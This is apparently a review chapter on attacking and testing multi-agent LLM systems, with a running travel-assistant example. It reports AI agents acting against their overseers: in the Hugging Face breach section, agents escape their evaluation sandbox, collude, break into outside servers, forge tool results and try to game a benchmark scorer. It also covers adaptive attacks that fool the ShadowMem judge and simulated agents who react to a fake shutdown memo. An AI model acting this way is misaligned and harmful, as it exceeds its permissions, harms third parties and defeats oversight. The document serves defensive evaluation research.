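ShadowMem uses one small model, with four billion parameters, both to keep notes and to judge the agent's calls. The notes cover the user's original intent, sensitive material, warning signs and any resemblance to known attack patterns. In one case the agent found a confidential strategy document, looked up a contact at another company and then tried to email him the document. ShadowMem allowed the first two calls but noted that the document was confidential and the contact was an outsider, and the judge blocked the email.

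Reading notes takes fewer tokens than rereading the full history. If each step adds 500 tokens, rereading everything before every call in a 100-step run takes about 2.5 million tokens. Reading 600 tokens of notes twice per step and the latest step once takes 170,000. The experiments used much shorter runs, so the measured reduction was smaller.

Wang and colleagues trained the model by reinforcement learning because it is hard to specify in advance what is worth noting. The memory manager receives credit for the judge's correct decisions at the current step and at later steps, with less credit for later ones. This rewards keeping an early detail that matters only later.

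The first test used tool chaining by a malicious user against an agent running on GPT-5.1.

| Defence | ASR | Legitimate tasks completed | Extra tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Trained judge that reads the full history | 16.7% | 77.8% | 12,900 |
| Judge and record, untrained | 0% | 0% | 7,300 |
| Judge and record, trained | 8.3% | 94.4% | 7,000 |

The untrained version stopped every attack because it blocked everything, including legitimate work. As with GroupGuard's removals, evaluating a low ASR also requires checking how the defence affects legitimate work.

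The published rates are all consistent with a test set of 24 attacks and, for the trained versions, 18 legitimate tasks. If the test set was that size, ShadowMem let two attacks through and the judge without a record let four through. Two in 24 is compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 1% to 27%. There is good evidence that a trained judge helps a great deal, but this test provides little evidence about whether the separate record catches more attacks than the full history does.

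The second test used Jiang and colleagues' task-injection attack, which spreads injections over several tool results. Wang and colleagues chose three models because they are easy to mislead: GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 235B. The attack succeeded in 93–98% of cases without a defence and in none with ShadowMem. The published rates are consistent with 56 attacks per model, so the true success rate against ShadowMem could still be as high as about 5% for each model. With ShadowMem, the models completed at most one fewer legitimate task out of 37.

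IPIGuard, an earlier defence, did nearly as well, with an ASR of 0–3.6% on the same attack, though it used more tokens and completed fewer legitimate tasks on two of the three models. The record did seem to matter here, since the trained judge without it let 8.9% of the attacks through on GPT-4o mini. The same test also qualifies AgentLAB's favourable results for screening, because a similar classifier cut the share of legitimate tasks completed from 62–87% to 24–30%.

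In the tool-chaining test, the ASR against ShadowMem rose to 12.5% when the attacker knew its design and tried to manipulate both the manager and the judge. It reached 25% when a much stronger attacking model could also read the record and the judge's reasons after each rejection. The successful attacks gave a false but innocent explanation in advance for facts that would appear in the record, and nothing in the run contradicted it. The injection attacks still failed under the same conditions, probably because the manager could compare the injected content with the user's genuine request.

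That difference suggests that the record helps when the evidence of an attack is somewhere in the trajectory and would otherwise get lost, but that it can't verify claims about the outside world, such as whether an approved copy of a file exists. A payment tool can verify some of these claims by consulting the booking system.

These results also cover only one of the four forms. Both attacks split a harmful task into parts, and Wang and colleagues leave goal drift and memory poisoning to later work. They mention MINJA, which plants malicious records in an agent's memory through ordinary queries alone, as an example outside their scope. ShadowMem might do worse against gradual steering, because its notes must omit some details and could easily omit a small nudge. In the tool-chaining test, a stronger penalty on long records raised the ASR from 8.3% to 20.8%.

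ShadowMem's training data came from the same attacks and environments as the test cases, though the cases differed. A new kind of attack would be a harder test. The tool-chaining attacks averaged only 3.4 turns, with a maximum of 24. Among those with six or more turns, the attack success rate was 7.1%, which is consistent with one success in 14. Every test used a single agent, but the travel assistant would need a record that covers all four agents, including any that an outside firm runs.

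### Eight simulated worlds

In the longest of these experiments, which ran for days instead of turns, an agent reopened a stored malicious address about 46 hours later. Barkley (2026) reports in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* that the start-up Emergence AI released the experiment as Emergence World 2 on 15 September 2026.

Inc. Russia gives the fullest account of the design. Seven worlds each ran on a single model (Claude Opus 4.8, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, Mistral Medium 3.5 or Qwen 3.7 Max), and the eighth mixed several. The ten agents in each world earned a digital currency, built tools, voted on laws and remembered past events. Most worlds lasted 16 days and the mixed one lasted 21. The Grok world ended on day four, when all its agents ran out of the energy the simulation required.

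The first attack came in three waves between days four and seven. The agents received a link to a malicious page from an unknown sender, then a similar message that appeared to come from a fellow resident, and finally a message with the malicious instructions in its text. Agents in all seven surviving worlds recognised the threat, but in several cases they saved the content in long-term memory as useful technical information.

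On day ten, the researchers showed every agent a forged memo, supposedly from their world's administrator, about a coming law that would shut down advanced AI systems, including their own world. In every world, agents began to act before anyone had verified the memo. Agents in the Gemini world passed a law in response within 78 minutes and several constitutional amendments over the next five days. In the DeepSeek world, some agents checked the claim and published a correction after 2 hours and 45 minutes, but the false version kept circulating. Agents in the Claude world took two days to publish a correction, and by then they had built other plans and beliefs around the threat.

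The remaining attack gave agents access to other agents' private memories. According to Techno-Science, none of the eight worlds withstood all three attacks. This means little for the Grok world, because it ended before the first attack could test it.

The experiment shows that harmful content can persist after the attack ends and despite a correct warning about it, but it does not give an attack success rate. Each model had a single world, so the 78 minutes and the two days could reflect chance as much as any difference between Gemini and Claude. The researchers also built the environment to expose weaknesses. A second copy of each world without the attacks would have shown which laws and beliefs the agents would have produced anyway.

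### When a run can be called safe

An attack that has done no harm by the end of a test run may still do harm later. Suppose a tester attacks the travel assistant in 100 separate runs and stops each one after the booking. The attack has already done harm in five runs. In another 30 it has done no harm but has left a false note in the profile, and in the remaining 65 it has done no harm and left no trace. The ASR at that point is 5%, but the eventual rate could be anywhere from 5% to 35%. Reporting the 30 runs as safe would hide this range, so the tester should count them separately as undecided.

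Running the test for longer narrows the range slowly. If an agent has a 5% chance per day of retrieving a stored note, a retrieval will occur in only 1 − 0.95¹⁶ ≈ 56% of 16-day runs where a note is present. It is faster to give the agents a task for which the note is relevant, as AgentLAB does in its second phase. This measures a, the chance that an agent acts on a note it has retrieved, but not r, how often ordinary bookings would lead an agent to retrieve the note. A tester needs both to estimate the risk in use.

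Stopping an evaluation at the first success also loses information. If the attacker keeps access to the travel assistant, stealing one itinerary or fifty counts as the same result, although the operator's losses differ greatly. Stopping when a call is blocked can be equally misleading. ShadowMem ends the run when its judge rejects a call, so its results do not show what would happen if the user continued with whatever the attack had already placed in the agent's context.

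A run is safe in a stronger sense if the attack did no harm and left nothing that a later step could use. To establish this, the tester has to search every store that an agent reads, along with permissions and scheduled tasks. The search can still miss a false belief that agents have reworded or merged with true ones, so it is best to also run later tasks that would reveal it.

### Removing the source does not clean the memory

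If the operator discovers the false hotel listing in March and blocks it, the note in the traveller's profile remains. Even if the operator deletes the note, the assistant may still have a yearly summary based on it, and the account agent may have copied the payment details into its own memory. The next time an agent updates the profile from the summary, the false preference returns.

An operator may be able to trace, revoke or repair what agents derived from the listing, depending on how the system stores its state. Yang and colleagues call recovery one of the main unsolved problems for defences.

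The simplest repair is to restore a backup from before the listing entered the system. This removes every copy, including those nobody has found, but it requires knowing the date of entry and loses two months of genuine notes. The operator can instead delete only the affected records, but this requires each record to list its sources, so that the operator can trace the listing to the note, the note to the summary and the summary to the account agent's memory. If the hotel agent left out the source when it wrote the January summary, the operator cannot trace the listing past the note.

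A security record may need cleaning as well. ShadowMem's manager recorded some false explanations as fact, and the judge would keep using them for as long as the record lasted. Neither kind of repair undoes effects outside the system, such as a payment to the wrong account.

The DeepSeek world showed that correcting agents is not a reliable substitute for cleaning their memory. The same problem arose without an attacker in the Claude world, where agents had decided among themselves to contact people outside the simulation. According to Inc. Russia, they kept this shared goal through four successive rounds of restrictions, including an explicit ban in their standing instructions. The researchers stopped them only by cutting off the means of contact.

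Emergence AI's researchers propose separating agents' memories and tools more strictly, which would limit how far a false note can spread. This separation would not help the travel assistant if the account agent needs to read the traveller's profile. In that case the payment check matters more, because it can stop the transfer in March even if nobody has found the note.

A tester can measure recovery by running the same later bookings on the repaired system and on a copy that never encountered the listing. If the repaired system sends more payments to the wrong account than the copy does, some of the listing's influence remains. If it no longer has the traveller's aisle-seat preference and passport number, the repair removed too much.

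## The July 2026 Hugging Face breach as a test of the definitions

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No outsider had compromised the agents, and nobody had told them to work together. In most experiments on collusion, adaptive attacks and long-horizon attacks, a researcher assigns the attacker's role. The breach tests how well the definitions work when nobody has assigned that role.

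The two main accounts, both published on 26 August 2026, are a technical report by OpenAI and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research wrote the second account. They studied the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning.

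### From a shared server to a break-in

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent receives a known flaw in a program and must use it to obtain a secret string called a flag. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access. But they could all install software from the same internal server, and they found that they could leave messages for one another on it.

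About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, without the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity.

| Date (2026, UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note on the server asking for a missing file, and other agents soon begin leaving notes |
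| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's staff to the message board; they let the evaluation continue |
| 4–6 July | Heavy agent traffic brings the server down; OpenAI replaces it, which erases the messages |
| 7–8 July | OpenAI restarts the evaluations, and agents open new boards |
| 10 July | An agent finds Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online and posts them on the board |
| 11 July | Agents read confidential files from a Hugging Face server in the early morning and run their own commands there by the afternoon |
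| 12 July | Agents gain administrator access to several systems; many agents stop running at about 01:30 |
| 13 July | Agents copy private source code, and Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI links the breach to its agents, informs Hugging Face and discloses its role |

OpenAI's description of the breach changed over time. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that the company later acknowledged limited use of four accounts on outside services and said that its next model, Astra, was not involved. The technical report adds that a different model from Astra's family took part in a later attack on OpenAI's own systems, on 19 July.

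### Collusion that nobody ordered

Several agents took part, and their objective was unauthorised. The instructions allowed each agent to use only its assigned flaw, and many agents noted in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope. One continued anyway, reasoning, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

The best evidence that the agents' actions depended on one another comes from a different project on the board. A team of agents had built an easier substitute for a target program and stored it on the server, with one agent responsible for the file. The file disappeared, and that agent did not respond. A second agent announced a countdown, received no objection and uploaded its own copy. The first agent later returned and accepted the takeover. This resembles the test of making one suspected colluder honest and watching whether its partner takes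 over its part.

Agents also changed their plans at one another's request. One asked the board whether it should email the owner of a private dataset to request access. Another vetoed the email as social engineering, and the first agent dropped the idea.

The size of the coalition is less certain, and neither report estimates it. METR counts about 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face or did something clearly instrumental to the attack, but some may have taken part only briefly. An agent that copied a posted method without responding to the others was not colluding. Among 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, an automated analysis found a direct assignment or a division of labour in 25, and an interest in helping other agents in 21. These categories overlap, and METR did not check them closely. The coalition may therefore have been much smaller than 700.

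Some agents acted against their own interests as the benchmark defined those interests. They risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results might help other agents. A definition that requires every colluder to benefit, like that of Foxabbott and colleagues, would exclude such cases. One agent hesitated because it still had a large budget, then went ahead after other agents urged it to. In laboratory tests of peer pressure, the peers often follow a script, but these agents could answer objections.

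Part of the incident was also a correlated failure, because most of the agents ran on one model and many had met the same obstacle. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks. Those tasks were 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board.

With enough copies of a model, a rare behaviour needs to occur only once. Suppose that one agent in 10,000 would open a message board. Among 20,000 independent agents, the chance that at least one does so is

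1 − 0.9999²⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%.

In a test with ten agents, the figure would be 0.1%. In the incident, agents opened two boards within about five hours, and whoever opened the second did not know about the first. A common cause can explain why so many agents were looking for a way to cheat, but it does not explain the takeover or the veto, which depended on other agents' messages.

The agents also had some encouragement to coordinate. OpenAI had trained the research model to collaborate through an official tool, and later found that training had in rare cases rewarded the use of improvised channels too. METR adds that agents may have mistaken assignments on the board for genuine instructions. If so, the messages worked much like prompt injections, although no outsider wrote them.

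The accounts disagree about what the agents wanted from Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were trying to find solutions to the tasks, and Fortune (2026), drawing on Hugging Face's post-mortem, gives a similar explanation. METR concludes that most agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. Of the 100 agents it analyzed, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts. METR classified the scorer as the main motive for about 60% of the agents and solutions or transcripts for about 30%.

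Either objective would have been unauthorised, so the disagreement does not affect whether this was collusion. It does affect which defence might work, because removing solutions from Hugging Face would not deter agents that were looking for the scorer.

### What the agents learned from failure

The agents were adaptive towards Hugging Face in the ordinary sense of the word. When its systems rejected some of them as bots, they looked for other ways in. After finding a method that exposed files but could not run commands, they searched for one that could.

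They also learned from one another's successes and failures. After one agent reproduced the file-reading method and posted its version, hundreds of others turned to the attack. Another agent tried, at a peer's urging, to force its own environment to reset and never reported back. Within about ten minutes, others were posting warnings on the board not to repeat the experiment.

The agent that ran the experiment could not use the result because its run had ended, but the other agents could, so the adaptive attacker in this case has to be the group. Counting attempts separately for each agent would understate both the attack budget and how much the attacker could learn from its attempts.

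The agents got very little feedback about the scorer, because an agent stops running once it submits an answer. A few left behind small programs that reported to the board when the scorer started. One of these programs revealed part of the command that ran the scorer, but none tested the assumption that most of the work depended on.

Within hours of opening the main board, the agents worked out how to calculate the flags without solving their tasks. They did not simply submit them, because they assumed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. Much of the attack on Hugging Face was an attempt to get around the check they expected. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI ran no such check, and the calculated flags would have earned full marks.

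The agents made rapid progress against obstacles that gave immediate feedback, but 1,200 of them did not correct a false assumption that they could not easily test. This is consistent with the view that feedback matters as much as the number of attempts. METR cautions that it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them.

### What the later steps inherited

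Several parts of the breach depended on what earlier steps had left behind, so it was also a long-horizon attack. On the evening of 11 July, agents took a key to Hugging Face's internal network. They used it to join the network late on 12 July and began copying source code less than two hours later. By then, all eleven agents that METR identified as the most important coordinators had stopped running, but the attack could continue because other agents had the access and the notes.

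Many individual steps in the breach were openly hostile, unlike the slow attacks in AgentLAB, where each step can look harmless. OpenAI says its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. The claim was made in hindsight, but it is plausible because Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several earlier signs.

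On 19 July, agents from a different model, running in a separate evaluation, found keys and code that the earlier agents had left in the server's storage. They used these to regain administrator access to the server.

Replacing the server on 6 July had erased the first board's messages, yet agents opened new boards two days later. OpenAI notes that the research model had trained while the first board existed, and thinks training likely made the idea of opening a board more available to the agents. If that is right, the influence was in the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), so deleting every message could not remove it. Changes to the model itself therefore belong on any list of what a system carries from one step to the next, alongside memory, files and permissions.

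The reports leave open whether one agent could have carried out the whole attack. OpenAI says an instance of the research model was responsible for the main chain of intrusions. METR attributes the first file disclosure and the first command run on Hugging Face's servers to two different agents, which shared their findings through the board. OpenAI's wording may be imprecise. But if one agent could have done everything, coordination was not necessary for the attack, though it may have made it faster or broader.

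### A campaign with human operators

The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 fits existing threat models more easily. By Anthropic's account, a group it linked to the Chinese state used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, against about 30 organisations and succeeded in a small number of cases. Human operators chose the targets, told the model the work was legitimate security testing and approved the main steps. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work.

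Outside security researchers questioned how autonomous the campaign had been and objected that Anthropic had not published technical indicators, such as network addresses or file signatures, that would let others check its account. Anthropic reported that Claude sometimes overstated its findings or invented credentials, so the operators had to verify its results. The 80–90% figure is Anthropic's estimate of how the work was divided, and does not show that the agents could have run the campaign without the operators.

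| Question | Espionage campaign | Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the harmful objective come from? | Human operators | The agents' attempts to pass a test |
| What was the attacker's position at the start? | User of an AI service | None, because no attacker had influenced the agents |
| Who could change the plan after a failure? | The operators and their agents | The agents, partly through the board |
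| What would closing the attacker's account achieve? | It would cut the operators off from their agents | There was no such account to close |

Threat models for multi-agent systems usually start with an attacker's position and the number of agents the attacker has compromised. For OpenAI, that number would have been zero when the evaluation restarted on 7 July. A filter for injected instructions in outside content would have caught nothing, because the messages that drew agents into the attack came from other agents on an internal server.

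For Hugging Face, the agents were a more familiar threat, outsiders with stolen credentials, and it made little difference whether a person had directed them. One event can therefore require two threat models, one for the organisation that runs the agents and one for the organisation they attack. The operator's model must also include harm to third parties who never agreed to deal with its agents.

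Byzantine fault tolerance partly avoids the problem, because it counts misbehaving members regardless of the reason. A threat model for agents could similarly begin by listing the agents that might share an unauthorised objective, the channels between them and the systems they can reach. It could then list sources of that objective, including an injection, a malicious user, an impossible task and training.

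The attacker's position would still matter for attacks that start outside, but limits on what agents can reach apply no matter where the objective comes from. OpenAI's planned changes include tighter network limits and isolation that does not depend on a single shared server.

### Limits of the case

The test conditions made the breach more likely. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, gave some of them enough budget to run for days, and included tasks that were probably impossible. Its research model was unusually persistent. In a later internal test, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the instructions and software that customers use. That result is preliminary, but it is a good reason not to apply the July rates to ordinary products.

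More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack took part in it. This rate covers only agents that had already found an unauthorised channel and stayed on it. Most of the agents that OpenAI launched never appeared on the board.

The agents showed few signs of restraint. At least one recognised the attack as malicious and decided not to take part. METR's search of the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it did so. Defences that rely on agents outside a coalition to report it would have failed here, although agents with an easy way to report might have behaved differently.

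The detailed evidence comes from one developer, OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had documented dozens of other incidents of agent misbehaviour across the major AI companies. These suggest the underlying problem is not specific to OpenAI, but they do not show that coordination on this scale would occur at other companies.

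The records are also incomplete. METR estimates that its transcripts cover a little over 90% of the main board's activity, and outsiders cannot check this because the transcripts are not public. GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the transcript reading for METR, although agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack. METR found no specific case of it lying, but could not rule out errors or deception.

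At least 96 transcripts contain false tool results that the agents inserted. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. These statements are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different logs. The cases METR found were small, obvious tests, but a more successful forgery would have been harder to notice.

OpenAI set the scope of METR's investigation and could redact non-public information from METR's report. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, the report's page on the forum LessWrong, called these terms extremely restrictive. The first sets of transcripts, about 285 in all, contained only around 30% of the relevant activity, but OpenAI provided much more data when METR asked.

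METR could not run the research model because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access after the incident. The investigators therefore could not rerun the same agents on the same tasks with the message board closed to measure how much the coordination added.

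## How to test a system against these adversaries

Researchers who test their own multi-agent systems can rerun them with one factor changed, which METR could not do after the Hugging Face breach. Yet most published security tests lack a comparison that isolates the effect of interaction between agents.

Yang and colleagues audited 44 works that mainly evaluate the security of multi-agent systems, including TAMAS and Colosseum. In 42 of them, the set of agents stays fixed during a run. The other two let agents create new agents, but only within limits and under a single administrator. These works therefore offer almost no evidence about attackers who join a running system or add members to a coalition.

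Twenty-one of the works study attacks that could also target a single agent, such as prompt injection, but only six compare the multi-agent system with a single agent. Thirty-six study attacks with no meaningful single-agent version, such as collusion, and 12 of these vary the relation between the agents. Some works study both kinds of attack. The counts are approximate, since the detailed coding marks eight works, not six, as having a single-agent comparison, but on either count most works lack one.

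Thirty-nine of these 44 works compare at least two conditions, but many compare a system with and without an attack, or with and without a defence. Such a comparison can show that the attack or defence works, but not that the interaction between agents caused the harm.

### What interaction contributes

Yang and colleagues distinguish four roles that interaction can play in an attack, and each needs its own comparison. The examples in the table are for the travel assistant.

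| Role of interaction | Example | Comparison | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited | The hotel agent obeys text in a listing, as it would if it worked alone | Give one agent the whole task | The ASR stays about the same |
| Amplified | A single agent sometimes obeys the text, but the account agent obeys it more often when the hotel agent passes it on | Give one agent the whole task | The ASR is higher with several agents |
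| Created by combination | A key in the request and an altered template do harm only together | Test each part alone, then both | Harm occurs only with both |
| Inherently multi-agent | The flight and hotel agents coordinate false reports | Keep both agents and their goal, but stop them from coordinating | The ASR falls |

When one agent does the whole task for comparison, it needs the same tools and permissions as the group. Suppose a malicious listing causes a wrong payment in 30% of runs with one agent and in 50% with four, so interaction adds 20 percentage points. If the single agent had no payment tool, its rate would be 0%, and interaction would seem to add all 50 points. Interaction can also lower the rate, for example if the hotel agent leaves the malicious text out of its summary, so the account agent never sees it.

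For collusion, the tester removes only the ability to coordinate, and still has to rule out common causes such as a shared source.

These comparisons are needed even with a full trace of what the agents did. A trace might show that a false note entered the profile and that a payment was later misdirected, without showing that the note caused the misdirection. Twenty of the 44 works examine full traces, but only one of those 20 reports an explicit graph of which events depended on which. Yang and colleagues recommend drawing this graph and then testing it by replaying the run with one element removed, such as the note.

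### Three success rates from the same ten runs

Thirteen of the audited works compute an attack success rate, but they count different events. Suppose all four agents in the travel assistant can write to one another and the hotel agent is compromised. In each of ten runs, it sends two malicious messages to each of the other three agents. A message succeeds if its recipient follows the instruction in it.

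| Unit | Successes | Cases | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message | 6 messages that the recipient followed | 60 | 10% |
| Agent | 5 agents that followed at least one message | 30 (three agents in each of ten runs) | 17% |
| Run | 4 runs in which at least one agent followed a message | 10 | 40% |

All three rates are correct. The rate per message is useful to someone designing a message filter, while an operator worried about customers needs the rate per run. The rate per run also depends on how much the agents communicate. If each message independently has a 10% chance of success, six messages give a 47% chance of at least one success and twelve give 72%. A fully connected group may therefore have a higher attack success rate per run than a star simply because its agents exchange more messages.

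*Seven Security Challenges That Must be Solved in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) proposes measures for systems whose agents belong to different organisations. They include the share of malicious prompts that the system blocks, the share of agents affected by each attack it misses, and the share of decisions that agents make without their peers. Reporting several measures is sensible because a system can do well on one and badly on another. Ko and colleagues have not tested the measures or shown that they predict harm.

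In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) set out two conditions for comparing attack success rates (ASRs). The rates must estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare, and each must measure its quantity validly. They liken a common mistake to a medical trial that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another. Comparing the best of ten attempts against one system with a single attempt against another is the same mistake.

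In an experiment with 100 harmful requests, Chouldechova and colleagues raised a model's temperature, which makes its output more random. The average ASR for a single attempt stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, but the success rates of individual requests became much more varied. An attacker who keeps trying may therefore do much better at one temperature than at another with the same average ASR.

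### How many runs a claim needs

If an attack has a 5.8% chance of success in each independent run, the chance of no successes in 50 runs is 0.942⁵⁰ ≈ 5%. A test with no successes in 50 runs therefore rules out only rates above 5.8%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same upper limit.

| Runs without a success | Highest true rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
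| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Kavathekar and colleagues report a 0% success rate for one set of collusion attacks in TAMAS. They tested 50 cases with Gemini 2.0 Flash and agents that chose who spoke next, and the two colluding agents never both called their harmful tools. With only 50 cases, the true rate could still be nearly 6%. The result also depends on counting an attack as successful only when both agents call their tools, since at least one did in 28% of the cases.

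Measuring a difference between conditions takes even more data. Suppose an attack succeeds in 55 of 100 runs when two agents can coordinate and in 40 of 100 when they cannot. If coordination had no effect, a gap of at least 15 points would occur about 3% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the true difference runs from about 1 to 29 points, so the effect could be trivial or very large. With 100 runs per condition, the test would miss a true 15-point effect more than 40% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 170 runs per condition.

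The tester can get stronger evidence from the same number of runs by using the same tasks in both conditions. Suppose that, out of 100 tasks, both attacks succeed on 35, both fail on 40, only the coordinated attack succeeds on 20, and only the uncoordinated attack succeeds on five. The totals are still 55 and 40, but if coordination made no difference, the 25 tasks with different results would split at least as unevenly as 20 to five only 0.4% of the time. Pairing helps because it keeps differences in task difficulty from affecting the comparison.

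Repeating a few tasks many times is much less informative. If a tester runs five booking requests 20 times each, and results for the same request have a correlation of 0.3, the 100 runs tell as much about bookings in general as

100 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.3) ≈ 15

independent runs. The 2025 code-execution study, with its ten repetitions of six variants, has this structure.

Small samples also make fixed thresholds less useful. Ko and colleagues suggest that a system could halt when one of their measures falls below 0.9. A system that blocks 45 of 50 test attacks has a measured block rate of exactly 0.9, but its true rate could be anywhere from 78% to 97%.

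### Judges, markers and harm

Many tests use a language model to decide whether an attack succeeded. Kavathekar and colleagues used GPT-4o for attacks that a program could not score from tool calls alone. They checked the automated scoring against 140 logs that people had labelled. Its F1 score, which falls with both missed successes and false alarms, was 100% for direct and indirect prompt injection, 90% for collusion and 75% for agents that contradict each other. If the logs were evenly divided among the six attacks, each of these figures is based on about 23 logs.

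The F1 score alone does not show how far a measured ASR is from the true one. For that, the tester needs the judge's sensitivity (the share of real successes it recognises) and its false-alarm rate (the share of failures it counts as successes). The two together give

measured ASR = true ASR × sensitivity + (1 − true ASR) × false-alarm rate.

If the true attack success rate (ASR) is 4% and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the measured ASR is 8.4%, made up of 3.6% real successes and 4.8% false alarms. More than half of the reported successes are therefore false. A judge with modest error rates may be good enough for measuring an attack that often works, but it can be useless for a rare one.

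Adaptive attacks make a judge's false alarms a bigger problem because each target receives many attempts. If the judge marked 5% of failed attempts as successes and its errors were independent, 100 failed attempts would produce at least one false success about 99% of the time.

The judge's error rates can also differ between conditions. Suppose that coordinated and separate attackers each succeed 40% of the time. Coordinated attackers tell a more consistent story, so the judge recognises only 70% of their successes, compared with 90% for separate attackers. If the judge also mistakes 5% of failures for successes in both conditions, the measured success rates are 31% and 39%, and coordination seems to weaken the attack. People should check a random sample of logs from every condition without knowing which condition each log came from.

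Where possible, the tester should avoid this problem by reading the result from records. For example, a program can check whether a payment went to an approved account without interpreting any conversation. But a precise check helps only if it measures the right thing. Chouldechova and colleagues give the deliberately absurd example of calling a response unsafe whenever it contains the word "hibiscus". The marker string in the conjunctive study was better because only a successful activation should have produced it, but it still did not measure harm.

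Kavathekar and colleagues' harmful tools are also simulated. One that is supposed to promote divisive articles only returns a sentence saying it has done so. The test therefore measures whether agents call the tool, and a real system might reject the call. In the travel assistant example, an agent followed a malicious message in four of the ten runs, which gives an ASR per run of 40%. If only one of those four runs ended in a diverted payment, counting only diverted payments lowers the ASR to 10%.

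It helps to record whether an agent follows the attacker's instruction, whether it requests a harmful action, whether the system carries out that action, and whether this causes a loss. An operator can then see which safeguard stopped the attack. It also helps to record the size of the loss. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) describes proposals to score the severity of a violation as well as its success, since a €5 overcharge is not equivalent to a stolen passport number.

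The reason an attack fails also matters. Kavathekar and colleagues distinguish immediate refusals, refusals partway through, failed attempts and successful ones. With the Magentic-One orchestrator, none of the ten models refused in any collusion case. The attack success rate was only 2–12% because the agents usually failed to complete the attack, so more capable agents that also don't refuse might succeed more often.

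### Why testing every combination costs too much

A group of 20 agents contains

20 × 19 × 18 ÷ 6 = 1,140

possible coalitions of three. Testing each with and without coordination doubles the number of conditions to 2,280. With three attack budgets (1, 10 and 100 attempts) and three lengths of interaction, there are 20,520. At 100 runs per condition, the test needs about two million runs and up to 76 million attempts.

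Only 18 of the 44 works in the audit report the exact number of agents, so readers of the other 26 cannot calculate how many coalitions the test left out. In a 20-agent system, one agent created during the run raises the number of possible three-member coalitions from 1,140 to 1,330.

Random sampling reduces the number of coalitions to test but can miss the most dangerous one. Suppose a tester picks 59 of the 1,140 coalitions at random and none can carry out the attack. The tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all coalitions can, but that could still be more than 50 coalitions. If only one coalition is dangerous, the sample has about a 5% chance of including it.

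Knowledge of the system helps more. If the 20 agents consist of five roles with four interchangeable copies each, a group of three agents can have only 35 different combinations of roles, counting those that repeat a role. The tester can use the threat model to exclude some of these, such as combinations that include an agent no outside firm supplies. The tester can also start with agents that hold important permissions or approve other agents' work, or estimate each agent's importance with a method like MASTRIKE's.

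### An affordable test for the travel assistant

Under the threat model, the only coalition to test in the travel assistant is the flight and hotel agents, which a reseller supplies. The operator runs the orchestrator and the account agent. The reseller wants travellers to buy its overpriced packages. It can change its agents' instructions between bookings and see what each traveller buys, but it cannot read the other agents' private messages.

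The test runs on a copy of the system with simulated travellers, prices and payments. A booking counts as harmful if the traveller pays at least €100 more than the cheapest available trip that meets the request. A program can calculate this from the booking records, and it separately counts any payments the traveller did not approve.

One condition gives the attacker all three abilities, and three others each remove one of them. A clean condition has no compromised agents.

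| Condition | The two agents can coordinate | The attacker learns from results | The assistant keeps its memory between bookings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | No compromised agents | No attacker | Yes |
| Full attack | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No coordination | No | Yes | Yes |
| No feedback | Yes | No | Yes |
| No memory | Yes | Yes | No |

Each control must remove only the ability it tests. In the control for coordination, both agents still promote the same package and use the same tactics, but each has a private notebook instead of a shared one, and neither knows that the other is compromised. In the control for feedback, the attacker prepares the same number of different instructions in advance and never learns which ones worked. In the control for memory, the tester restores the assistant's original profile and records before every booking but lets the attacker keep its notes, which separates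 what the system carries forward from what the attacker learns.

The attacker gets 200 practice bookings at the start of each attack condition, so that it can develop a method suited to the abilities it has in that condition. An attacker that practised with a partner and was then tested without one would be unfairly weak. The practice bookings use different travellers from the test.

The same 100 simulated travellers then go through every condition, and each makes 14 bookings:

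1. During the first ten, the compromised agents are active. The attacker can revise its method after each booking in the conditions with feedback, and starts afresh with each traveller.
2. For the next two, the tester replaces both compromised agents with honest ones but leaves the assistant's memory alone. These bookings call for stored preferences, so they can reveal delayed harm.
3. The operator then carries out its normal clean-up, and the traveller makes two final bookings.

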